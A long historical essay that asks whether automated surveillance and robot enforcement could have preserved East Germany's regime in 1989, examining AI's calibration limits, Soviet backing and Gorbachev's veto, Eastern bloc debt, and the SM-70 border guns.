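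Any such system needs a threshold for how suspicious a person must look before being flagged. Lowering it catches more real opponents but also more innocent people, whose treatment creates new grievances. Raising it reduces those mistakes but lets more opponents through. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this "the autocrat's calibration dilemma", and they argue that better technology cannot remove it because real opponents are so rare.

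Their arithmetic is easy to apply to East Germany. Suppose a system screens 16 million people, 2,500 of whom are activists, and correctly classifies 99 per cent of the activists and 99 per cent of everyone else. It finds 2,475 activists but also flags about 160,000 innocent people, so only about 1.5 per cent of those it flags are activists.

The objection about false alarms is weaker for East Germany than for most states. The Stasi had 91,000 full-time officers, so each would have had fewer than two false alarms to investigate. It also knew most of the activists already, but it needed a way to identify the tens of thousands of ordinary people who would march in October. In August, many of them could not have said whether they would march, because their decisions depended on what others did.

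Software would also have had to learn from people who were hiding their opinions. Anastasopoulos and Lian add that citizens change their behaviour once they know what the system looks for, and that local officials distort the figures they report to their superiors. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) describes research that tested this with Chinese censorship data. AI censored less accurately where there had been more censorship and repression, and its accuracy fell further during crises, when people revealed what they thought. More data did not easily solve the problem. A system trained on East Germany's obedient 1980s would therefore have been least reliable in the autumn of 1989.

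This resembles the economist Ronald Wintrobe's older idea of the "dictator's dilemma". Repression makes people hide their discontent, so the dictator cannot tell how secure he is. Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2026) model this dilemma formally in *Is there really a dictator's dilemma?* When a regime is repressive enough, neither the ruler nor the opposition knows how popular the ruler is. He may then mobilise his forces when there is no threat, or leave them in barracks when there is a real one. Elections with limited competition ease the problem by revealing some discontent in a controlled way, and can allow the ruler to repress more.

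East Germany had no such elections. In the local elections of May 1989 the government announced that 98.85 per cent had voted for the official list, but church and opposition groups who watched the count found evidence of fraud. The leadership could learn nothing about its popularity from the result.

Obedient machines would have made the first of the ruler's two choices easier. Suppose an unsuppressed revolt would do him 100 units of harm and mobilising people does him 20. He then mobilises only when the chance of a revolt is above 20 per cent. If mobilising machines does him 2 units of harm, he mobilises whenever the chance is above 2 per cent. He could then put machines on the streets every Monday without knowing whether they were necessary. But a permanent show of force can itself make people angry, as a penalty does in Kuran's model.

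China gives some idea of how these effects balance. According to Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*, recorded protests there have continued to rise although the state has built one of the most advanced surveillance systems in the world. They acknowledge that surveillance may still prevent some protests. It makes organising more dangerous, but it does not resolve grievances such as unpaid wages and polluted water.

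During the pandemic, China assigned people colour-coded health ratings that determined whether they could travel. Anastasopoulos and Lian report that in 2022 officials in Henan province apparently turned the codes of bank depositors red to stop them from travelling to a protest. Protests against the pandemic restrictions spread to several cities that November, and in December the government suddenly lifted most of the rules but continued to pursue some of the protesters. People who believe a system sees everything can be kept obedient by fear even when the system works badly, but their fear may turn to anger when they see it fail.

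Writing alone in October 2026, Lian argues in *Authoritarian AI’s Last-Mile Problem* that surveillance does not ensure enforcement, because rulers still depend on people who can shirk, defect or disobey. Obedient robots are the only technology that would remove this problem, so his argument supports the idea that automated enforcement would matter more than automated surveillance. In East Germany, however, most of the delay in 1989 came before anyone had to enforce anything. The Stasi told the leadership in September why people were leaving, but Honecker's government had no response for police or robots to carry out.

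## What Soviet backing supplied and how it ended

East Germans who did not protest after 1953 feared the Soviet army as well as their own police. Soviet tanks had ended the revolt that June, and for the next three decades anyone who considered rising against a communist government in the region had to expect them again. The Soviet guarantee consisted of these troops and the belief that they would come, and that belief kept people quiet without anyone having to fire. Moscow also sold its allies oil and gas on favorable terms, and its support gave their leaders an authority that few of them had won at home.

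### Troops, and the belief that they would come

On 17 June 1953 the East German police lost control of the streets in many towns. Soviet commanders declared a state of emergency and sent in tanks, and at least 55 people died. In Hungary in October 1956, the party leadership called for Soviet troops on the first night of an uprising, and some Hungarian soldiers joined the rebels. A new prime minister, Imre Nagy, then accepted a multi-party system and announced that Hungary would leave the Warsaw Pact. On 4 November the Soviet army attacked Budapest and installed another government. About 2,500 Hungarians and 700 Soviet soldiers died.

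In 1968 Czechoslovakia's party leader, Alexander Dubček, ended censorship and began political reforms. There was no uprising, but in August several hundred thousand Warsaw Pact troops invaded to stop him. The Czechoslovak army stayed in its barracks on its government's orders. Soviet leaders justified the invasion by saying that the fate of each communist country concerned all the others. Western writers called this the "Brezhnev Doctrine", after the Soviet leader of the time.

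The Soviet army protected communist governments from their own people and kept those governments in line with Moscow. Automated enforcement could have done the first job in East Germany in 1953, and perhaps in the first days of the Hungarian uprising in 1956, because in both cases the government wanted to crush a revolt but lacked the forces. It would not have helped Moscow in Czechoslovakia in 1968, because machines under Dubček's control would have protected the reforms Moscow wanted to end.

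In 1989 the largest Soviet force abroad was in East Germany. Kramer, in *The Demise of the Soviet Bloc*, puts it at 380,000 troops, about one for every 42 inhabitants. Carl Bildt, a former Swedish prime minister, put it at 500,000 soldiers in a 2019 Project Syndicate article. He may have included civilian staff and families, who brought the total to about 550,000 when the force went home in the early 1990s. The Soviet Union also had roughly 70,000 troops in Czechoslovakia and about 50,000 each in Hungary and Poland, but none in Bulgaria or Romania.

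Soviet troops put down no revolts after 1968, and they deterred revolt mainly because people believed they would act. In December 1981 the Soviet leadership privately ruled out sending its army into Poland, but the Poles could not know that. Kramer counts the expectation of Soviet intervention among the main deterrents to uprisings after 1956.

### Cheap oil

The allies imported most of their oil from the Soviet Union. From the mid-1970s, the price was set at the average world price over the previous five years. The allies paid mainly in goods, many of which would have been hard to sell in the West.

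Under the formula, they got a large discount when world prices rose and lost it when prices fell. The table applies the formula to approximate world prices, but actual contracts also depended on exchange rates and side agreements.

| Year | World price per barrel | Price under the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | $37 | $17 |
| 1986 | $14 | $31 |
| 1989 | $18 | $21 |

By 1989, Soviet oil was no longer cheap by this measure. Its remaining advantage was that allies could pay for it with buses and machine tools instead of dollars.

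That advantage is hard to value, and economists have argued about its size since the early 1980s. Michael Marrese and Jan Vaňous estimated the subsidy at tens of billions of dollars over the 1970s. They reasoned that the Soviet Union sold fuel below the world price and overpaid for manufactured goods in return for military bases and political loyalty. Critics replied that the estimate was based on too low a value for East European goods, and that members of any closed trading bloc pay each other prices that differ from the world's.

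The dispute is over what the machinery sent to the Soviet Union would have sold for in the West, which nobody could observe. Suppose the Soviet Union sends oil worth $100 on the world market and receives machinery in exchange. If a Western firm would have paid $50 for the machinery, the subsidy is $50, but if it would have paid $80, the subsidy is $20.

The allies' dependence on Soviet oil is much less doubtful. In 1981 Moscow told East Germany that it would cut deliveries from about 19 million tonnes a year to 17 million. Honecker asked the Soviet envoy whether two million tonnes of oil were worth destabilising East Germany. The country was refining some of the crude and selling the products to the West, so it lost hard currency as well as fuel. Robot police could not have replaced the oil, even if they had run on electricity from East Germany's own brown coal.

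### Borrowed authority

Party leaders in the region owed their positions to Soviet power, and could tell discontented citizens that Moscow would not allow any other system. That argument worked only as long as Moscow backed them. Soviet backing mattered most in East Germany, which shared a language and a past with the richer West Germany and had little reason to exist apart from socialism.

Gorbachev's reforms turned Soviet authority against leaders who had relied on it. In November 1988 the East German government stopped distributing *Sputnik*, a Soviet magazine that had become too critical of the communist past. When Gorbachev came to East Berlin for East Germany's fortieth anniversary in October 1989, the crowds ignored Honecker beside him and chanted "Gorby! Gorby!" Honecker lost authority by the comparison, and neither human nor automated policing could have restored it.

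### What Gorbachev told the allies

Gorbachev later claimed that he told the allied leaders as early as 1985 that the Soviet Union would no longer rescue them. Savranskaya largely accepts this in *The Logic of 1989*, her introduction to *Masterpieces of History*. That collection of 122 Soviet, European and American documents includes Politburo minutes and the diary of Gorbachev's adviser Anatoly Chernyaev. She relies on Chernyaev's recollection of a meeting in March 1985, just after the funeral of Gorbachev's predecessor. According to Chernyaev, Gorbachev told the leaders that there was "no more Brezhnev Doctrine" and that he would not interfere even if they asked him to.

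Kramer rejects the story. He says that the transcripts, which the Russian authorities declassified in December 2010 after his repeated requests, contradict Gorbachev's account. He adds that Chernyaev became Gorbachev's adviser only in 1986 and so could not have known what Gorbachev said at the meeting. Savranskaya acknowledges that she wrote without the transcript. The evidence on this meeting therefore favours Kramer.

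Other records from those years show that Gorbachev still meant to hold the alliance together. In March 1985, days before he took power, he called on the allied parties' ideology secretaries to be ready "to defend socialist gains", a phrase from the Brezhnev Doctrine. In mid-1986 he told a Polish party congress that those gains were irreversible. Gati, reviewing an article version of Kramer's study, agrees that Gorbachev at first continued much of his predecessors' policy.

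Savranskaya has better evidence for a change of tone. In June 1985 a hardline Soviet official published an article in *Pravda* attacking "national models" of socialism. Gorbachev rebuked the official's superiors and let the allies know that the article did not express the leadership's view. The official and his chief later lost their posts. That October Gorbachev told a Warsaw Pact summit that each ruling party bore full responsibility for its own country.

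Savranskaya and Kramer quote what is almost certainly the same speech, which Gorbachev gave at the Foreign Ministry in May 1986. Both include his remark that the Soviet Union could no longer lead its allies "by the hand to kindergarten", but only Kramer includes his next point, that any initiative the allies took without Soviet support would be "doomed from the start". Chernyaev remembered Gorbachev using the kindergarten image in March 1985, but he may have misdated the 1986 remark.

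As late as April 1987, Gorbachev defended the 1968 invasion of Czechoslovakia, telling a questioner in Bratislava that Moscow and Prague had come "to the right conclusions then". Soviet public statements began to change in March 1988, when a communiqué with Yugoslavia promised unconditional respect for every socialist country's independence. That June, Gorbachev told a party conference that imposing a social system from outside, "let alone" by military means, belonged to the past.

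Economic concerns were a major reason for the shift. Gorbachev's first reforms had disappointed him, and he wanted to spend less on the army and get technology from the West. Chafetz (1991) names the declining value of the East European alliances to Moscow as one of three causes of the new policy, along with Gorbachev himself and the Soviet public's dissatisfaction with the party.

### The United Nations speech and the secret decision

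On 7 December 1988 Gorbachev announced at the United Nations that the Soviet Union would withdraw 50,000 troops and 5,300 tanks from Eastern Europe within two years, without asking NATO for anything in return. This was less than a tenth of its troops there but, according to American intelligence analysts, about half its tanks. Honecker, whose country was the most affected, learned of it three days beforehand. The chief of the Soviet General Staff, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, resigned. Some members of the Soviet Politburo warned that people would take the cuts as a sign that Moscow would no longer help its allies.

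They would have been right. In October 1988 Georgy Shakhnazarov, another of Gorbachev's advisers, wrote to him that crisis might engulf the whole socialist world at once and that Moscow must rule out military force completely. Kramer calls the problem the "Khrushchev Dilemma", after the Soviet leader who faced it in Hungary in 1956. If a violent revolt broke out, sending troops would ruin Gorbachev's reforms and his relations with the West, but if he did not send them, his opponents in Moscow might remove him.

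In January 1989 Gorbachev's aide Vadim Zagladin proposed reviewing every promise the Soviet Union had made to defend other states. The foreign and defence ministers and the head of the foreign trade commission reported to Gorbachev on 25 March. They concluded that the Warsaw Treaty covered only attacks from abroad. The treaties with East Germany and Czechoslovakia did mention defending "socialist gains", but they argued that the wording was too general to oblige Moscow to send soldiers. They advised against changing the treaties, because doing so could destabilise the allies. They also rejected Zagladin's suggestion of telling the Americans in confidence, because they expected the news to leak.

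According to Kramer, Gorbachev then persuaded the Politburo and the Defence Council to agree that the Soviet Union would not use force even if the allied governments fell. This protected him by making his colleagues share responsibility. They also agreed not to tell the East European leaders, for fear of demoralising them. Kramer quotes the ministers' memorandum at length but not the decision itself, so the decision's formal status is less certain than the advice behind it. Savranskaya, who believes that Gorbachev never seriously considered force, sees the decision as less of a turning point.

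### How people learned of a secret

A secret decision to withdraw Soviet backing could embolden protesters or frighten their rulers only once they guessed it. According to *Nichols on Kramer*, the key to the events of 1989 is why East Europeans were no longer afraid enough of Soviet intervention.

Suppose that in late 1988 a cautious East German thinks there is an 80 per cent chance, or odds of 4 to 1, that Moscow would send troops to save his government. Suppose also that each event below is half as likely if Moscow still intends to send troops as if it does not. By Bayes' rule, each event then halves the odds.

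| Event | Odds of intervention | Chance of intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Before the United Nations speech | 4 to 1 | 80 per cent |
| Gorbachev announces troop cuts, December 1988 | 2 to 1 | 67 per cent |
| He rules out interference in any state, July 1989 | 1 to 1 | 50 per cent |
| A Solidarity adviser heads Poland's government, August | 1 to 2 | 33 per cent |
| Moscow accepts the opening of Hungary's border, September | 1 to 4 | 20 per cent |

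The invented numbers illustrate how a series of ambiguous events could reveal the decision. In his July speech to the Council of Europe in Strasbourg, Gorbachev said that any attempt to limit the sovereignty of other states, including allies, was impermissible. When Hungary opened its border in September, a Soviet spokesman merely called the step "unusual" and said it did not directly affect his country.

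Honecker was slower to lower his estimate of Soviet support. That same month Yegor Ligachev, a conservative member of the Soviet Politburo, visited and assured him that Moscow fully supported East Germany. Until the day Honecker fell, he and Mielke still hoped that Gorbachev would approve a crackdown, according to Kramer.

Automated enforcement would have deterred people differently from Soviet backing. The machines would have been visible in the streets, and nobody would have had to guess what a foreign government would do. But they would have had no precedent like the Soviet crackdown in Budapest in 1956, so people would have had to learn from experience how much force the machines would use.

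### Did Moscow stand aside or push?

The political scientist Jacques Lévesque called the Soviet acceptance of these events "the enigma of 1989", because great powers do not usually give up a group of allied states without a fight. Savranskaya replies that the behaviour is puzzling only if one starts from the balance of power or the earlier invasions. Gorbachev wanted to bring his country into what he called a "common European home", and using force would have destroyed that plan and probably his career. She points out that Lévesque himself concluded that by 1989 the use of Soviet force had become very unlikely and counterproductive.

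Historians disagree more about what Gorbachev did instead of using force. Garton Ash, in The New York Review of Books, acknowledges that Gorbachev sometimes nudged the allied parties towards bolder change but thinks he mostly accepted what others did. Kramer describes a much more active policy, in which Gorbachev "expedited" change at many points where he could have stopped it.

In August 1989, Gorbachev spent forty minutes on the telephone with Mieczysław Rakowski, the Polish party leader, who had threatened to block Mazowiecki's appointment unless his party received more ministries. Gorbachev "recommended" that he avoid a long confrontation with Solidarity, and Rakowski dropped his demand straight afterwards. Kramer thinks this intervention saved the new government. Garton Ash, apparently referring to the same call, quotes Rakowski's diary, in which Rakowski himself says that emergency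 rule would not help and Gorbachev agrees that a new martial law is impossible.

The rest of the Polish evidence tends to support Kramer. In July General Wojciech Jaruzelski, by then Poland's president, tried to keep Solidarity out of office by warning that neighbouring states would dislike it, but Gorbachev's colleague Alexander Yakovlev publicly contradicted him. In August Ceaușescu, who had condemned the 1968 invasion, asked the allies to take joint action against Solidarity, and the Soviet Politburo refused. After Mazowiecki took office, Gorbachev sent the head of the KGB, the Soviet secret police, to Warsaw to tell the Polish communists to help the new prime minister.

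In East Germany, Gorbachev told the Politburo on 7 October that leaders were often so afraid of offending a colleague that they kept him after he could no longer do his job. He separately discussed with Krenz the need to replace Honecker, and after returning to Moscow he called Honecker a "jackass" in front of his aides. Soviet officials also told the party leadership through every available channel that they wanted change without repression.

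Soviet troops in East Germany were ordered to stay in their barracks, according to Kramer, who cites the memoirs of the Soviet ambassador, Vyacheslav Kochemasov. General Snetkov's offers of help to the East Germans are hard to reconcile with this order. He may have made them as a courtesy, or in the hope that Moscow would change its mind. Bildt describes Soviet marshals waiting at their headquarters south of Berlin for an order to march, but he gives no source.

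Moscow did less in Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia and Romania. The Soviet Politburo met on 23 December, while people were dying in Bucharest, and did not seriously discuss sending troops. The next day the American government indicated that it would not object to Soviet intervention, but Gorbachev still sent no troops.

### A veto on local force

Whether automated enforcement could have saved Honecker's regime depends heavily on which view is right. If Moscow only stood aside, he lost an outside army, and machines could have taken its place. But if Moscow was actively preventing repression, he would have needed its permission to use them or the strength to act without it.

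Kramer argues that Moscow was preventing repression. He writes that East Germany's leaders planned to crush the protests with their own police and soldiers, without Soviet help, and gave up because Moscow objected. A massacre on the Chinese scale would have required at least Soviet acquiescence, because the country had so many Soviet troops and the Stasi had such close ties to the KGB. He believes the East German and Czechoslovak leaders would have followed the Chinese example if Moscow had not objected. In Romania, where Soviet influence was weakest, Ceaușescu did order his men to fire on protesters.

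This probably overstates the effect of Moscow's objection alone. In Leipzig on 9 October, the size of the crowd decided the outcome that night, and Adamec had several other reasons for opposing force in Prague. Romania also differed from its neighbours in other ways, such as having a leader who had removed everyone able to contradict him. But if Kramer is even partly right, machines would have removed Honecker's doubts about the militia without removing Moscow's objection.

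Gorbachev had ways to enforce his veto without fighting. Kramer thinks Soviet pressure and threats would have been enough to keep Hungary's border closed in September if Gorbachev had wanted that. Cutting off oil would have hurt East Germany more than Hungary's defiance did. In the earlier model of a leader's decision, staying in power was worth 100 and using force subtracted 40, so force was worth 60 to a leader with perfectly obedient machines. If losing Soviet oil and protection reduced the value of staying in power to 50, force would be worth only 10, less than the 30 a modest exit was worth.

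Machines could also have weakened Moscow's reasons for the veto. Shakhnazarov and others urged reform largely because they expected violent revolts that would drag in the Soviet army. If each ally could put down a revolt by itself, Gorbachev would not have faced the Khrushchev Dilemma, and a cautious Soviet leadership might have left its allies alone. But Gorbachev wanted money from the West German government and would still have had to justify the killings to it. Soviet policy might have developed quite differently if the machines had arrived in 1980, but if they arrived only in the autumn of 1989, Moscow would have had little time to reconsider.

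### Who would have built the machines?

East Germany had neither the industry to build automated enforcement machines nor the dollars to buy them. The most likely supplier was the Soviet Union, which already supplied most of East Germany's weapons. Moscow would have decided how much control of the machines to hand over, and it had never readily given up control. East Germany's army was the only one in the Warsaw Pact whose combat forces were all permanently assigned to the alliance's joint command, under a Soviet marshal.

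If Moscow had kept the power to approve each operation or switch the machines off, they would have helped Honecker no more in October 1989 than the 380,000 Soviet soldiers who stayed in their barracks. They might have helped him less, since a Soviet general could at least offer help on his own initiative. Moscow could also have used the machines against Honecker. When Gorbachev learned on 11 October that Krenz was about to move against Honecker, he could only wait for the result, but with the machines under his command he could have guaranteed that Krenz succeeded.

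If Moscow had instead sold the machines outright, without any hidden control, East Germany would still have needed spare parts and software repairs. If a tenth of the working machines broke down every month and no parts came, about half would still be running after six months, and a little over a quarter after a year. A leader could crush one wave of protest with such a force, but might not have enough working machines left to crush a later one.

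A Soviet-built force would also have depended on who governed in Moscow. Kramer is certain that if one of Gorbachev's older rivals had taken power in 1985, the Brezhnev Doctrine would have remained in force, and he thinks the Soviet army was still fully capable of enforcing it. Soviet soldiers had shown that they would obey in April 1989, when they broke up a demonstration in Tbilisi, the capital of Soviet Georgia, and killed 19 people on the orders of local commanders and against Gorbachev's wishes. Under a different Soviet leader, the East European governments could have relied on soldiers like these and would have needed machines much less.

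## Debt and the need for Western credit

A government that crushed its protesters in the autumn of 1989 would still have needed hard currency for the grain, machinery and spare parts it bought in the West. By then several East European governments were borrowing mainly to repay earlier loans, which gave Western banks and finance ministries some power over their future.

### How the debt grew

In the early 1970s governments in the region began borrowing from Western banks to buy modern equipment. They expected their new factories to make goods that would sell in the West and pay off the loans. But as the historian Stephen Kotkin explained in a Princeton University *Perspective on* interview, they had little that Western customers wanted, so they could repay the loans only by taking out new ones.

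Some of the money never went into factories. In 1971 Honecker committed East Germany to raising living standards and production together. Gerhard Schürer, who ran the State Planning Commission, told the party's Central Committee in the autumn of 1989 that more of the borrowing had paid for grain than for machinery, and that the grain was used up within a year. His colleague Werner Jarowinsky said that exported bedroom furniture brought in 19 pfennigs for every mark. *Die Jahre 1989 und 1990* (Brenke 2009) quotes both men from the minutes.

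Once a country has borrowed heavily, its debt can grow even if it stops living beyond its means. If *D* is the debt at the start of a year, *r* the interest rate and *X* the surplus of hard-currency exports over imports, the debt a year later is

*D*(1 + *r*) − *X*.

A country that owes 10 billion dollars at 10 per cent interest and balances its trade will owe about 19.5 billion after seven years. The debt stops growing only when the export surplus covers the interest.

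Gorbachev gave Krenz the example of Poland when they met in Moscow on 1 November 1989. According to the East German record, the Wilson Center's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1989), he said that Edward Gierek, Poland's leader in the 1970s, had borrowed 48 billion dollars, and that the Poles had since repaid 52 billion and still owed 49 billion. His figure for the remaining debt is higher than the usual estimates, but the example shows how a country can repay more than it borrowed and still owe as much as before.

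A government in this position could cut imports and export more, which left less in the shops at home, or it could keep borrowing and accept the lenders' conditions. Gorbachev told Krenz that in 1987 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) had threatened to suspend Hungary's loans unless its leader, János Kádár, met a long list of demands. Krenz replied that this was not East Germany's way.

### What each country owed

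The table gives rounded estimates of each country's hard-currency debt at the end of 1989, before subtracting the country's holdings in foreign banks. Published figures differ by a billion dollars or more. Baltic Worlds' *When debt-ridden elites left the scene* (2009) puts the region's total at about 90 billion dollars, slightly less than the sum of the table's estimates.

| Country | Debt in billions of dollars | Debt per inhabitant | Payments to Western creditors |
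|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 41 | $1,100 | Behind, and repeatedly renegotiated |
| Hungary | 20 | $1,900 | On time |
| East Germany | 20 | $1,200 | On time |
| Bulgaria | 10 | $1,100 | On time until March 1990 |
| Czechoslovakia | 8 | $500 | On time |
| Romania | less than 1 | less than $50 | Almost all repaid |

Hungary owed the most per inhabitant. It joined the IMF in 1982. Its debt roughly doubled in the second half of the 1980s because it borrowed to cover interest and to keep living standards from falling. It never missed a payment, but it had to stay on good terms with its lenders to keep borrowing.

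Debt affected how Hungary guarded its border. An electric alarm system along the frontier with Austria alerted the guards when someone touched the wire. By the late 1980s it was obsolete, and animals set off most of the alarms. The government would have had to buy replacement wire in the West for hard currency. Miklós Németh, who became prime minister in November 1988, left the money for it out of the budget, and soldiers began taking the fence down in May 1989.

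West Germany announced a new loan of one billion marks soon after Hungary let the East Germans out in September. Németh has always denied that he let them go in exchange for money, and he had political reasons to open the border anyway. But his government depended on West German credit, so it had little reason to keep them in.

Bulgaria's debt grew even faster, from roughly 3 billion dollars in the mid-1980s to about 10 billion. In March 1990, four months after Zhivkov's fall, the government stopped repaying the principal, and soon it stopped paying interest too. Banks refused new loans and imports collapsed. By the following winter people were queuing for rationed food, and strikes and protests forced out Prime Minister Andrey Lukanov, who had plotted against Zhivkov. Zhivkov's successors thus faced the worst of the debt crisis, which police on the streets could not have ended.

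### Schürer's warning

Schürer had tried for years to change East Germany's course. In 1988 he asked Honecker to rethink economic policy because of the rising debt (Schürer 1988, *Schreiben Gerhard Schürers an Erich Honecker mit Überlegungen zum Volkswirtschaftsplan 1989*). In May 1989 the planners told a small group of Politburo members that by 1991 the country would be unable to pay its creditors. Gorbachev said he had once raised the debt with Honecker, who curtly told him there was no such problem.

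After Honecker's fall, Krenz asked for a frank account of the economy. Schürer, Beil and colleagues (1989) submitted *Analyse der ökonomischen Lage der DDR mit Schlußfolgerungen* to the Politburo on 30 October. Five officials wrote it, including the ministers of finance and foreign trade and Alexander Schalck, who ran a secret network of companies that earned hard currency for the state. They produced 37 numbered copies, each marked for destruction at the end of the year.

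"Analysis of the Economic Situation of the GDR, with Conclusions" put East Germany's debt to the West at 49 billion valuta marks, up from 2 billion in 1970. The valuta mark was an accounting unit equal to one West German mark, so the debt was about 26.5 billion dollars. Hard-currency earnings covered only about 35 per cent of hard-currency spending, and the rest had to come from bank loans and other sources. Bankers usually worried when a country's annual repayments and interest exceeded 25 per cent of its exports, and East Germany's came to 150 per cent.

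The officials then calculated how large an export surplus the country would need each year to remain able to pay.

| Year | Export surplus needed, in billions of valuta marks | Debt at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 2.0 | 55.5 |
| 1991 | 4.6 | 62.0 |
| 1992 | 6.7 | 63.0 |
| 1993 | 9.2 | 62.0 |
| 1994 | 10.2 | 60.0 |
| 1995 | 11.3 | 57.0 |

Even after six years of growing surpluses, the debt would have been higher than in 1989. The surplus needed in 1995 was almost as large as the country's total exports to the West in 1989, about 12 billion valuta marks. The officials saw no realistic chance of achieving it.

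Stopping the debt from growing in 1990 alone, they wrote, would require a cut of 25 to 30 per cent in living standards and would make East Germany "unregierbar" (ungovernable). Ungovernability was a prediction about how people would react, and it is the part of the warning that automated enforcement might have changed. Two days later Krenz gave Gorbachev the same reason, saying that a cut of 30 per cent was not politically feasible, though a leader with automated enforcement might have thought it was.

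But Schürer and his colleagues added that the country could not produce enough goods for export even if people accepted the cut. Industrial equipment was on average more than half worn out, and productivity was 40 per cent below West Germany's. *The Collapse of the GDR Economy* (German History in Documents and Images, January 1990) gives similar reasons and also reports that emigration had sharply reduced the labour force. Although automated enforcement could have kept workers from protesting, it could not have made their products sell in the West.

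#### Asking Bonn for money

The officials wanted to avoid the IMF, which they expected to demand the privatisation of companies, an end to subsidies and an end to state control of imports. Instead they proposed working more closely with Western companies and asking the West German government for another 2 to 3 billion valuta marks in credit by 1991. As security they could offer the fees that West Germany would pay between 1996 and 1999 for use of the roads to West Berlin.

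The draft also suggested that, in return for credit, cooperation with West Germany could make the existing form of the border between the two states superfluous before the end of the century. Someone crossed out this passage by hand in the Politburo's working copy on 31 October. The border opened nine days later, and East Germany had received nothing for it.

Gorbachev was astonished by the figures Krenz reported. He offered to keep delivering raw materials and advised Krenz to prepare the population gradually for the truth, but he did not offer money. He said it was absurd to think that the Soviet Union could support 40 million Poles.

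Schalck went to Bonn on 6 November and asked for about ten billion marks in loans. Two days later the West German chancellor, Helmut Kohl, told parliament that he would discuss large-scale aid if the party gave up its monopoly of power, allowed independent parties and promised free elections. Automated enforcement might have let Krenz refuse those terms without fearing the crowds, but he would not have received the loans.

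### Was East Germany bankrupt?

The figure of 49 billion was much too high. A later estimate, based on East German files and figures from the Bundesbank, West Germany's central bank, puts the debt at 19.9 billion marks, or about 10.8 billion dollars. It appears in a footnote to a published record of the party's December 1989 congress on the website gvoon. The estimate is lower than the figure in the table of debts by country mainly because the Bundesbank subtracted the money East Germany held abroad.

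Brenke explains how the planners came to believe the larger number. After a payments crisis in 1981 and 1982, East German financial institutions reported higher interest payments than they made, which created a hidden reserve and discouraged politicians from spending more. In 1989 officials also kept some foreign assets secret from the Central Committee. Brenke concludes that the country was not insolvent and notes that it was borrowing more than ever on international markets.

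Krenz's own figures should have raised suspicion. He told Gorbachev that interest payments were 4.5 billion dollars a year on a debt of 26.5 billion. That is a rate of 17 per cent, at a time when banks were lending dollars at roughly 9 per cent.

We can roughly recalculate the cut in living standards. At 9 per cent, interest on 19.9 billion marks would have been about 1.8 billion. The draft plan for 1990 already included an export surplus of 0.3 to 0.5 billion, leaving a gap of about 1.4 billion. Schürer and his colleagues thought they had to close a gap of nearly 8 billion. If the cut is proportional to the gap, it falls from 25–30 per cent to about 5 per cent. That would still have been unpopular, but a government that could survive the marches could probably have imposed it.

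A 1999 study by Armin Volze, quoted at length in GESIS's *List of authors* (a German data archive's catalogue), similarly concludes that no acute payments crisis set off or accompanied the 1989 revolution. Volze attributes this to the government's determination after 1982 to keep paying its debts whatever the consequences. Factories wore out during this time, and Volze says the government's methods seriously damaged the economy.

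But the leaders of the time believed the larger number, and this exaggerated figure may have persuaded Krenz that he could not manage without Bonn. It cannot explain why nobody attacked the marchers in Leipzig on 9 October, because most of the Politburo did not see the analysis until three weeks later.

### Did insolvency bring the governments down?

Kotkin makes the best-known argument that debt helped bring down the communist regimes in *Uncivil Society* (2009), which includes a contribution by the historian Jan Gross. He argues that communist systems had no reason to exist unless they were better than capitalism, and by the 1980s they were losing badly. Their leaders had borrowed to avoid hard choices and now depended on the capitalist system they were supposed to replace. In an extract reprinted in Far Outliers' *1989* (2023), he writes that Gorbachev's withdrawal of support exposed this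 failure. The protests then set off what Kotkin calls a political bank run.

Baltic Worlds concludes that once all the alternatives seemed exhausted, it no longer made sense for the leaders to turn their security services on the population. Automated enforcement would not have helped in that case, because the leaders would still have been defending an economy they did not know how to run.

The historian Fritz Bartel argues in *The Triumph of Broken Promises* (2022) that after the oil shock of 1973, governments on both sides of the Cold War had to break promises to their people about jobs, prices and living standards. Elected Western governments could impose the losses and survive. Communist governments had justified their rule by protecting people from such losses, so they borrowed to put them off. When leaders in Poland and Hungary could not borrow enough, they shared power, partly because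 they needed popular consent for austerity.

Automated enforcement would not have given the leaders the confidence that Kotkin says they lacked. But if they lacked popular consent, as Bartel argues, a government with automated enforcement might have cut wages and raised prices without that consent.

Romania is the hardest case to explain by insolvency. Dublin Review of Books' *Out of the Ice* (2009) puts Romania's foreign debt at 10.2 billion dollars in 1981, when Ceaușescu, who feared foreign influence, decided to pay it off. The government cut spending on housing, education and health, and in the winter of 1984–85 it supplied households with a fifth as much electricity as in 1979. Ceaușescu announced in April 1989 that Romania had repaid its debt, but he was dead by the end of the year.

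Insolvency was therefore not necessary for a regime to fall. But Bartel's argument holds up better than Kotkin's "bank run", since Ceaușescu had imposed the losses that other leaders avoided, and many Romanians hated him for it. His human enforcers were still able to keep order through eight years of austerity, and in November 1987 they suppressed a revolt by factory workers in the city of Brașov.

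According to Baltic Worlds, the other governments saw what had happened in Romania and understood that they could hardly copy it. East Germans could watch West German television every evening, and West Germany would give any of them a passport. Cuts like Romania's might have led East Germans to leave in large numbers unless the government closed every border.

Czechoslovakia owed about 500 dollars per person and had no trouble paying, yet its party leadership resigned a week after police beat student demonstrators. Prime Minister Adamec opposed using force mainly for political reasons, though he also feared a Western boycott. Debt could have affected Czechoslovakia only indirectly, by weakening neighbouring governments first.

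*Uncivil Society* has chapters on East Germany, Poland and Romania but none on Czechoslovakia or Hungary. A reviewer in the Dublin Review of Books regrets this, and argues that the ruling class would not have considered giving up power without growing pressure from the population, whether or not the economy collapsed. Garton Ash's objection that states can live with large debts for a long time also fits the record. None of the six governments fell because it missed a debt payment in autumn 1989.

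Debt reduced what leaders could hope to gain by holding on to power. Krenz had a report predicting that East Germany would become ungovernable, so he had less to fight for than Honecker, who did not believe the debt problem was real. Debt was therefore a reason to give up power in East Germany, Hungary and Poland, but a weak one in Czechoslovakia and not a reason in Romania.

### The guns on the border fence

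East Germany had already used a simple form of automated enforcement. In the early 1970s its border troops began fitting the fence facing West Germany with SM-70s, metal cones packed with explosive and about a hundred small, sharp pieces of steel. The troops mounted the cones at three heights and pointed them along the fence. When someone pulled or cut a thin wire beside them, the nearest cone fired at whoever was there.

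About 60,000 SM-70 spring guns eventually covered more than 400 kilometres of the border, which was nearly 1,400 kilometres long. The Berlin Wall had none. The SM-70 could not distinguish an adult from a child or a deer, and animals and bad weather sometimes set it off. But some border guards looked away, aimed to miss or escaped to the West themselves, and for the leadership the SM-70 solved that problem at the fence.

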